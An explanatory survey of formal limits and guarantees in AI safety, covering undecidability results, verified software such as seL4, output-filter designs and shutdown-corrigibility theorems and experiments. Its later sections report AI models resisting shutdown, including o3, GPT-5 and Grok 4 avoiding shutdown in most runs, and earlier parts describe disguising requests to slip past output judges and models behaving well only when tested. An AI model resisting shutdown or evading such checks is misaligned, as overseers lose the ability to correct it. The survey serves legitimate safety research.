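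**Unverifiability** is the claim that people cannot verify proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents with complete certainty. Brcic and Yampolskiy derive this from Rice's theorem. Yampolskiy adds that even for a single program, the proof or the software that checks it may contain a mistake, so confidence in the proof is only ever probabilistic. This is correct, but it applies equally to bridges, aircraft and published mathematics. It gives no reason to think the remaining doubt must be large.

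The survey's conclusion is less pessimistic than the thesis it discusses. Brcic and Yampolskiy hold that 100% safety cannot be guaranteed, partly because deduction has limits and partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. They think probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a more precise result with stricter definitions. They define three properties for a system that may answer a question or say "don't know".

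- The system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
- It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. A system that can never solve one such problem fails this test.

They prove that no system can have all three. The simplest version adapts the halting proof to a system A that always finishes and whose task is to judge whether programs stop.

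1. Write a program G that asks A whether G stops.
2. If A answers yes, G loops forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.
3. If A answered yes, the answer would be false. Since A is accurate, it never answers yes.
4. G therefore stops. People who trust A can work this out in a few lines, but A can never say it.

The full proof works even if A never finishes, because its version of G inspects a written record of A's run without waiting for an answer. The result also holds if A uses randomness, in which case A must have zero probability of answering yes.

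The halting theorem shows only that A must fail on some program, but here A fails on one that people can easily settle. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to harm, provided that A always finishes and does no harm itself. Their program does harm only if A calls it harmless, much like the one Pérez-Acle builds against a sound verifier. They also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit of T steps, there is a program on which A must say "don't know" unless A itself runs for nearly T steps, even though a short argument shows that the program will not stop within T steps.

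Panigrahy and Sharan call the definition of trust the key to their proof. Accuracy alone shows only that G stops if A is accurate. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they conclude that G stops and count the problem as solved. But this assumption may rest on a proof, on tests or on very little, and the human solution to G is exactly as reliable as the assumption.

The result sounds so damaging because of how it defines human-level reasoning. A system fails the definition if it leaves a single problem unsolved, even one built to defeat that particular system. If "human-level" meant solving nearly all the problems that people care about, the proof would not rule out a system with all three properties. Relaxing the accuracy requirement does not help in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and whose stated probabilities need only be within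 0.25 of the truth. For each such system, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains.

They answer three objections. The first is that this is a worst-case result. They agree that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, but think it important to know the limits of a technology that attracts so much money. They also suggest, more tentatively, that programs which call the system about themselves may not be far-fetched once systems are general-purpose. The second objection is that developers could teach A the answer for G. They reply that the improved system would have its own version of G. The third is that people make mistakes too. They reply that they claim only that people can solve some problems the system can't, not that human reasoning is superior.

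The last reply is a large concession, because a similar trick works on people. A person who never says anything false cannot say "I will never say this sentence", although anyone who trusts her can see that it is true. A second AI that assumed A was accurate could likewise solve G. The limit is on what a reasoner can say about programs that depend on its own answers, so it gives people no general advantage over machines. For someone trying to control an AI, the drawback is the same as with any sound verifier, which must leave some safe programs unapproved.

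### Two arguments without a formal proof

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that AI would be uncontrollable in the long run even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. They mean machinery that learns and no longer needs people to maintain it or make its parts. Controlling it would require a feedback loop that detects its effects on the world, predicts where they lead and corrects the harmful ones. They argue that no feedback loop could do all this, because the machinery would have far more physical effects than sensors or models could track, and effects too small to measure can grow into large ones.

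The second half of the argument is that some parts will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them survive and get copied, and selection will make these parts more common over time. Hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do. Ellen and Landry therefore expect the machinery to gradually change the planet towards conditions that suit hardware, until people can no longer live there.

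One reply is that a sufficiently capable AI with good goals would foresee this and prevent it, if necessary by shutting itself down. Ellen answers that this assumes what is in dispute, that the AI could detect and correct its own side effects. But the AI would only have to notice the effects that threaten people, and some of these, such as a change in the temperature of the atmosphere, are large and easy to measure. The argument needs a reason why dangerous changes would escape correction until it was too late. That most physical effects go unmeasured is not such a reason, since it is true of every machine. Evidence about how quickly errors build up in machinery that copies itself, and how many of them can be corrected, would be more relevant.

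The philosopher Marcus Arvan, in the journal *AI & Society*, argues against relying on interpretability (the study of what a model has learned, often by examining its internal workings) and alignment. Infinitely many rules fit a language model's test results, however many tests it passes. Some of these rules produce good behaviour until a particular condition arises and bad behaviour afterwards. Looking inside the model only adds more observations, which also fit many rules. Arvan concludes that researchers can never reliably establish that a model has learned the rule they wanted.

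This is a version of Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which Brcic and Yampolskiy connect to the "no free lunch" theorems. By the same reasoning, nobody could have grounds to trust a bridge. People learn from experience because they treat some rules as more plausible than others, so Arvan's argument counts against alignment only if the bad rules are plausible. Nothing about steel makes it likely to hold until an arbitrary date and then give way. But training could conceivably produce the rule "behave well during tests" in an AI system that can tell when people are testing it.

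## The answer that AI can be built so that it can be checked

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to establish it afterwards. CSER had already replied that engineers study particular programs, and Melo and colleagues add a method for producing programs whose alignment is guaranteed from the start.

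### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues assume that a judge already exists, a program that takes a system's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. They call a system aligned if the judge would return True for its output on every input. They then build systems in three steps.

1. Choose a finite set of base models and prove that each one has the desired property.
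2. Choose a finite set of operations for combining models, and prove that each operation preserves the property.
3. Build systems only by applying these operations to these models a finite number of times.

Every system built this way has the property, just as every theorem follows from its axioms. There are infinitely many such systems, and a program can list them. The list leaves out some aligned systems, but an engineer needs only one that can perform the required task.

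Their clearest example is the property of always halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of such layers. Anyone can therefore know that such a network halts without looking at what it has learned.

Halting is unusually easy to preserve when components are combined. Harmlessness is harder to preserve, because two components that are harmless separately can be harmful together, such as one that writes persuasive letters and one that finds the home addresses of elderly people. Melo and colleagues don't offer a set of operations that preserves harmlessness in this everyday sense. They describe their article as a restatement of established theorems without an empirical contribution, and leave the application to language models for later work.

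### An output check with a safe default

For alignment itself, Melo and colleagues propose a filter. The model, which must always halt, produces an output, and the judge examines it together with the input. If the judge returns True, the system releases the output; otherwise, it releases a default output that the judge is known to accept for that input.

Everything the system releases has passed the judge, whatever the model inside has learned. The filter never has to determine whether the model is aligned, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. However, the filter makes the system slower, and the system loses some accuracy whenever the default replaces a useful answer.

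Melo and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates how likely it is that a picture shows a cat. The training examples are labeled 0 or 1, but the model may still output 1.3, which isn't a valid probability. A final step that moves every output into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability, but not that the picture shows a cat.

The filter is only as reliable as its judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They see Constitutional Classifiers, trained filters that block harmful outputs of language models, as a practical version of their scheme. But these classifiers are learned judges, and nobody has proved that they recognise every harmful output. Melo and colleagues also point out that users can disguise a request so that the model accepts it, then translate the answer back into the harmful form. A judge that sees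 only the disguised exchange may approve it.

### How an agent loop can break the guarantee

A language model generates text until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. Each call to the model therefore halts, and a judge can check the result.

An agent calls the model repeatedly, feeding in the results of its earlier actions, until the model indicates that the task is finished. This outer loop may never end, even though every call inside it does. A judge that needs a final output may therefore never get one. Some reasoning models add another loop. In one technique that Melo and colleagues describe, the software keeps the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that it continues.

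Checking every call separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judge was defined for single outputs. A judge that approves any bank transfer below £100 would approve ten thousand of them in a row. To catch this, it would have to examine the whole history of actions.

Melo and colleagues restore halting with a counter for the whole agent, or with a hidden parameter that forces the model into a final state after a fixed number of rounds. They also suggest a utility function of the form

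U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with the running time t. After some time T, the cost exceeds every possible reward, so continuing is never worthwhile. This is a weaker safeguard than the counter. A penalty stops only a system that really maximises U, whereas a counter stops any program that cannot tamper with it.

Melo and colleagues argue that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, so that a checker could in principle find out whether a system is aligned. They are careful to say that halting doesn't itself make the system aligned. But halting alone isn't enough to make alignment decidable. Given input n, a program can simulate a machine M for n steps, as in Pérez-Acle's proof about responsiveness, and print something harmful if M has stopped. The program halts on every input, but it is harmless on all of them only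 if M runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every M. Alignment becomes decidable if the inputs also have a fixed length, as in Melo and colleagues' neural network example, or if a fixed limit on steps restricts how much the program can read. Checking every input is then possible in principle, though seldom in practice.

### A gatekeeper that may turn safe programs away

Melo and colleagues' method is for people who build their own systems. A gatekeeper who receives programs from others has to decide which to let in, and Pérez-Acle's admission theorem gives the conditions under which the gatekeeper can do so.

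Let P be the set of programs that the rules permit. Within P is a smaller set O of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper does its job if the set A of programs it actually admits satisfies

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. The theorem states that a gatekeeper that always answers can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough.

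The proof is short. A gatekeeper that always answers correctly decides its own set A, and any procedure that decides a suitable A can serve as a gatekeeper. The same argument works for confirmable sets. If the gatekeeper must admit every permitted program, O equals P and the earlier impossibility results apply again. A workable gatekeeper is therefore possible only if it may reject some permitted programs.

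Suppose the gatekeeper need only admit programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. It can recognise these programs from their text, and all of them are safe. Real gatekeepers apply the same principle to far more useful programs. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system admits an extension only if it can prove that the extension is safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof for the gatekeeper to check.

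These gatekeepers also reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many for very crude rules on tiny machines with three to five states. A rule that admitted only machines without the forbidden operation let in 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For confidentiality, the share of safe machines admitted fell from 35.3% to 10.9% under a rule that admitted only machines that publish nothing. More careful analysis would admit more, since an exact check is possible for machines this small. The theorem doesn't establish whether a checkable set exists that includes the AI systems people want to use, so somebody has to find one.

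### What formal verification has achieved

The best-known verified system of substantial size is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may access). *Proof Statistics*, from the research group Trustworthy Systems, gives seL4's size in 2009, when the group first completed the proof.

| Measure | seL4 in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code |
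| Verified part | 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, written by people and checked by machine |
| Total effort, including design and coding | About 25 person-years |
| Bugs found in the C code | 160, of which 144 came to light during verification |

The proof had about 27 lines for each verified line of code. The 25 person-years included time spent on new research, tools and libraries, and the group thought it could repeat the work in less than ten.

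Since then, the seL4 project has extended the proofs to cover the machine code on some hardware. The proofs also show that, if the system is set up correctly, the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. The project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. In that time it found small defects in every class of code and assumptions that the proofs leave out, including the boot code and assumptions about the compiler and hardware. This is the project's own record, but because the verified and unverified code belong to the same kernel, the difference is good evidence that the proofs helped prevent defects.

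Verified components have also withstood deliberate attacks. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on AI and verification, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that seL4 and other verified components held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The test was part of HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

Still, seL4 is small, and its engineers could state exactly what it should do in terms of memory and permissions. Nobody can yet write a comparable specification for a language model that answers any question a user might ask.

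### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Two papers proposed extending this approach to powerful AI. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can. Melo and colleagues summarise the proposal as combining AI components with proven safety properties, provable contracts, and hardware that complies with them. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues presented a framework they called guaranteed safe AI.

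*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists three approaches to making systems that are guaranteed to meet a specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. They are turning what a model has learned into verified code, building formal models of how an AI affects its environment, and assembling large systems from verified parts, starting with the hardware.

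In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that analysed a neural network that had learned to add numbers, and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. Researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the method would capture only part of what a system has learned. For example, a physicist can write down the algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one she uses to recognise her mother's face.

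The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put the idea into practice with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement on deploying powerful AI only through a verifiable gatekeeper.

ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. It stopped selecting a team to develop machine learning for the programme and moved the £18 million to software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he thought ARIA would probably have chosen nobody, and that leading AI models would soon gain many of the necessary capabilities anyway. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes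 this to rapid AI progress, which it says had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The revised programme, which runs until the end of 2027, is building an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce verified software, with a focus on cybersecurity. One team from its earlier work on physical systems interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. As of May 2026, neither Ammann nor ARIA had reported an advanced AI system operating in the physical world with a mathematical safety guarantee. They attributed the change of course to the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment, so it does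 not show that such a guarantee is impossible.

### Can anyone specify harm in the physical world?

A proof about a physical system only covers a model of that system. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery drone never comes within two metres of a person. The proof depends on assumptions about wind, sensors and how people move, and if one of these is false, the drone may hit someone. The specification may also leave out something important, since a drone more than two metres away can still hurt someone by dropping its parcel.

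Andrew Dickson makes this the main objection to guaranteed safe AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules from which a machine could derive the consequences of an action. Even with such rules, getting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification in AI safety have mostly dismissed them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports the method as part of a wider portfolio of research but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends the research but says that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct.

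This objection defeats any promise to prove that a powerful AI will never harm anyone. It is less damaging to narrower guarantees, because a proof doesn't always need complete rules. The drone's engineers could assume only that gusts stay below a certain speed, without modelling the weather. Their proof would hold whenever that assumption is true, and they could measure how often gusts exceed the limit.

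Ammann's programme tries to include uncertainty in the guarantee. Its specifications could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to the system doing nothing, and its models would allow for uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. While the system runs, a monitor would check whether its observations still fit the model, and a backup controller could take over if they don't. These measures would help with errors that show up early, such as a slowly failing sensor, but less with harms that arrive without warning or that the model doesn't represent.

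Another reply is to let the AI learn its model of the world in a form that people can check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model through experience while building a simpler symbolic version for verification. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by the simplification. Replacing a vague worry about bad models with a measured error would be real progress. But an error measured under familiar conditions may not predict well the error under unfamiliar ones, and a highly capable AI could create conditions nobody has seen before.

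Engineers can also avoid most of the physical world by proving something only about the software through which an AI acts.

### Proofs written by AI

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) take this approach and use AI to do much of the proving. They verified PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents. This kind of framework carries out the actions that a language model requests, such as sending a message or changing a file.

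Their method makes no assumptions about the model. The proof represents the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any action whose type is on a fixed list. Dafny must then prove that the framework obeys the safety policy for every action the procedure could return, however clever or hostile the model is.

The proof connects an abstract machine, which represents the framework's safe behaviour, to a more detailed model of how the framework operates. Moon and Varshney show that the two start in matching states and that each step of the detailed model matches a step of the abstract machine for the same action. They also show that when the abstract step obeys its policy, the matching detailed step obeys the real policy. The abstract machine is safe for every sequence of actions, so by induction the detailed model is safe too.

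This avoids the problem of predicting what an arbitrary program will do, because the framework only has to block a forbidden action when the model requests it. It would also stop Franco and Gershenson's relay, the agent that runs a dangerous program if a harmless one finishes, as long as the dangerous program can act only through the framework. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. The guarantee no longer applies if the agent can exploit an operating system bug to act by another route, so they recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer.

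The guarantee covers actions such as unauthorised network connections, payments and file deletions. It doesn't cover lies, because the type of action used to send a sentence doesn't determine whether the sentence is true. An agent could also cause harm using only permitted actions, for instance by sending bad medical advice to someone it is allowed to message.

Moon and Varshney built a pipeline of AI agents that reads the framework's source code and writes the specification, the detailed model and the proof. When Dafny rejects a proof, the agents revise it and try again. Because Dafny checks every step, nobody has to trust the agents that wrote the proof, but people still have to trust Dafny, the safety policy, the links between the two descriptions, and the assumption that all external effects pass through the framework.

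This is early evidence that AI can reduce the effort of proof, which was the largest part of the work on seL4. It is uncertain how much AI would help with larger systems, since PocketFlow is deliberately minimal. The need for verification is also growing as AI writes more code, and AI-written proofs will have to keep pace. Ammann cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line software toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

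Ammann also expects AI to help with neural networks that control physical systems, where a conventional proof may be infeasible. A person or an AI can instead search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If a checker confirms that the number always falls as required, the system must settle down. Researchers can now train neural networks to find such functions. The guarantee still depends on the model of the physical system.

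AI helps less with the specification problem. Moon and Varshney's pipeline drafts specifications, and an information barrier prevents it from producing one that is true merely by construction. Further tests reject specifications that are empty or that fail to distinguish safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. These checks help guard against meaningless proofs, but a specification can pass all of them and still permit something its users would consider harmful, which Dafny cannot detect.

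Ammann recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, trust in a system depends more on its specification and the assumptions around it. Her programme is therefore looking for tools that show people the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification before they rely on it. It also covers how the people a system affects should take part in deciding what risk is acceptable, which a proof checker cannot do.

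## Theorems about shutdown, and the assumptions that can be dropped

A specification may turn out to be wrong, so people will want to be able to switch a system off and correct it. A shutdown button may not be enough if the system pursues goals and can interfere with the button, because staying on helps with most goals. Several theorems list conditions under which an agent will interfere with its own shutdown. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one condition on each list, so designers can use the lists as guides.

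### Rewarding an agent for shutting down

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. Their agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes, and they look for a utility function that meets five requirements.

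1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents it builds, including later versions of itself, also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

The obvious design rewards the agent for doing its normal task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 points and there is an even chance of a press. By giving up one point of the task, the agent can cut that chance to 10%. If shutting down earns 4 points, the agent expects 7 points from leaving the button alone and 8.5 from interfering. Now suppose shutting down earns 20 points, and giving up one point of the task would instead raise the chance of a press to 90%. The agent expects 15 points from leaving the button alone and 18.9 from getting someone to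 press it. Soares and colleagues prove that for any manipulative action of this kind, some reward for shutdown is low enough, or high enough, to make the action worthwhile.

A reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives here, but the value of the task changes as the agent works. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, proposed a correction called utility indifference, which keeps the two cases equal. Let U_N score the normal task and U_S score shutting down. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus

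f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E is the average it expects after taking action a. It then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't sacrifice any of its normal task to change the chance of a press.

The correction creates new problems. Suppose the agent writes software for construction machinery. It has no incentive to make the machines obey the shutdown button, because f compensates it for whatever it loses under U_S when they fail to stop. When the button is pressed, the agent shuts itself down but the machines keep running, which violates the fourth requirement. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define the problem in a way that separates the agent's decision to obey from whether it and its subagents have actually shut down.

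The correction can also reward the agent for arranging its own shutdown. Suppose the normal task is worth 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The average without a press is then 10, and f gives the agent that same average after a press. The agent therefore expects 10 points if it builds the arm, so it builds it, even though pressing the button doesn't change how the coin landed.

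These proofs rule out particular utility functions. Soares and colleagues thought it possible that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work, but did not prove it. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. Holtman later constructed a safety layer for utility maximisers in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". The agents also have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the layer.

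### Thornley's conditions

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more general theorems that do not assume the agent maximises expected utility. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press, and the agent shuts down immediately after a press. His first theorem states that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will reliably try to cause it.

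In outline, the proof concerns an agent that thinks one step ahead and treats each action as a lottery between continuing and shutting down. If the agent prefers continuing, it prefers the action with the highest chance of continuing, which is trying to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed.

The table lists the six conditions and a seventh, completeness, which the other two theorems use. The last column gives Thornley's view of what would happen if designers built an agent without that condition.

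| Condition | What it requires | If designers give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | A preference between two options does not depend on which others are available | Utility indifference does this, but has the problems described above |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its next choice when it evaluates an action | It could not think even one step ahead, so it would hardly be useful |
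| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The agent cares about what follows from tampering, not about tampering itself | This is a natural candidate, but nobody could be confident that a trained aversion to tampering was strong and general enough |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent | Training might achieve this, but it is hard to see how it would help |
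| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | The same applies |
| Better chances | An agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B | It would lack a basic requirement for sensible action under uncertainty |
| Completeness | The agent ranks every pair of options as better, worse or exactly equal | Thornley is exploring this possibility |

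The first theorem would not be a problem if useful agents had no preference about when they shut down. Thornley's second theorem shows that this is unlikely for an agent with complete preferences. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it must regard them as exactly equal, so anything better than X is also better than Y.

In Thornley's example, an agent runs for a short or a long time and discovers between zero and five facts. For a given length of run, it always prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can consider each short run exactly as good as at most one long run, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the pairs. In at least 30, it prefers either the short run or the long one, and so has a reason to tamper with the button.

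His third theorem shows that a patient agent will accept a lower score now to tamper with the shutdown button. Suppose an agent prefers scores of 6, 2 and 5 over three steps to scores of 6 and 2 followed by shutdown. If it is patient, it may also prefer 5, 2 and 8 to 6, 2 and 5. By transitivity, it prefers 5, 2 and 8 to 6, 2 and shutdown, so it will give up a point now to keep the button unpressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Designers can't simply make it impatient, because useful work often requires planning ahead.

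### Giving up complete preferences

People often have incomplete preferences. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the law firm raises its offer by £100. If she had thought the two careers exactly equally good, the extra money would have made her prefer law.

Thornley's proposal uses such gaps. Designers would train an agent to have preferences only between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four when the runs are the same length, but it would have no preference between the short and long run in any of the 36 pairs. The second theorem assumes completeness, so it no longer applies.

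*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines lacking a preference as choosing at random. When the agent can choose a length directly, it picks one at random and then does as well as it can in the time available. Thornley has proved that, given some further conditions, the agent will be neutral when it can only influence the probabilities of different lengths. A neutral agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

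For example, suppose an agent has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work will score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, in which case it will score 9. It can spend time writing a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser writes it. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late.

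### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward function to train this behaviour and tested it on simple agents in a single gridworld, a small grid of squares where an agent moves around collecting coins. Cullen and colleagues extended the tests to neural networks, many gridworlds and language models. In each gridworld, a run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent moves onto a button that delays shutdown.

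The agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is 0.9, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long run in both of the first two rounds. In round three, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Because the agent can't remember what it chose, it can't alternate deliberately, and its best policy is to choose the length at random. Dividing by m removes the advantage that long runs would get from offering more coins.

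Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. On 200 gridworlds not used in training, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality, while those trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 and 0.77 under two standard training algorithms. The agents trained with the new reward were also more useful, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting randomly kept these agents from fitting too closely to the training grids.

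The first results for a language model showed an almost perfect neutrality of 0.96, but Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the answer options explained part of their language model results. They reran the experiments on four larger models with the order randomised, and reported the new figures in an October 2026 update to their post *Towards shutdownable agents*. They trained each model on 2,048 prompts that described a task and asked the model to choose when to shut down and how well to do the work. On new kinds of task, neutrality ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training, and usefulness was at least 0.99.

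They then gave the models choices that did not appear in training, like the one about the script. A fully neutral model would never give something up to influence its shutdown. The table shows how often the models did this, including on a separate test where it raised the expected score only slightly.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new reward | Small-gain test, ordinary training | Small-gain test, new reward |
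|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training moved all four models in the direction Thornley's theory predicts, but on the main test they still accepted a loss to influence shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. Added randomness doesn't fully explain the change, because it could only push the rates towards 50%, and two models fell below 50% on the small-gain test. The models still took the action in 95% to 100% of cases where it raised the score at one length without lowering it at the other. But the tests were multiple-choice questions about imaginary jobs, and Cullen and colleagues have yet to test agents that could resist being switched off.

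### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the neutrality that makes agents safe also makes them perform poorly. Suppose that pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five and gives access to a thousand extra coins. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, yet it scores perfectly on usefulness, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad compares this to a man who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that paying them affects whether he goes to jail.

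Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley answers that neutral agents can still be useful outside gridworlds, where an agent is uncertain when it will shut down. A neutral agent would plan like someone who is sure that nothing she does will change when she dies, and such a person can still do good work. The researchers have not yet tested this experimentally. The loss of usefulness would also depend on what counts as shutdown. If a flat battery counted, a neutral robot would not interrupt its work to recharge, so designers would have to define shutdown narrowly.

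Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition, too, does not by itself stop an agent from creating subagents that resist shutdown. They reply that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was building. This makes the problem easier to notice, but it does not meet the fourth requirement in *Corrigibility*.

Neutrality is a poor safeguard against bad goals unless it is easier to train reliably than good goals. Thornley expects it to be easier because trainers can directly observe how long a run lasts, but not whether an agent has learned what people value. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well different conditions carry over to new situations.

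Thorstad also doubts that the theorems describe the dangerous case. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

If the request only changes the agent's beliefs, Thornley's first theorem still applies. An agent that now expects a bad outcome if it keeps running will prefer shutdown and try to cause it. If the agent dislikes defying a request as such, it violates the condition of indifference to attempted button manipulation. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure of training this aversion reliably. Thorstad replies that trainers need to instil it only if the agent would otherwise ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe,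 and Thornley has not shown that it would.

The evidence from current models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply, so much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. However, nothing in the experiment would have caused serious harm.

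### An agent that is unsure what people want

Thorstad's point about evidence comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which drops the assumption that the agent knows how good its actions are. In its model, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

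Suppose that the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
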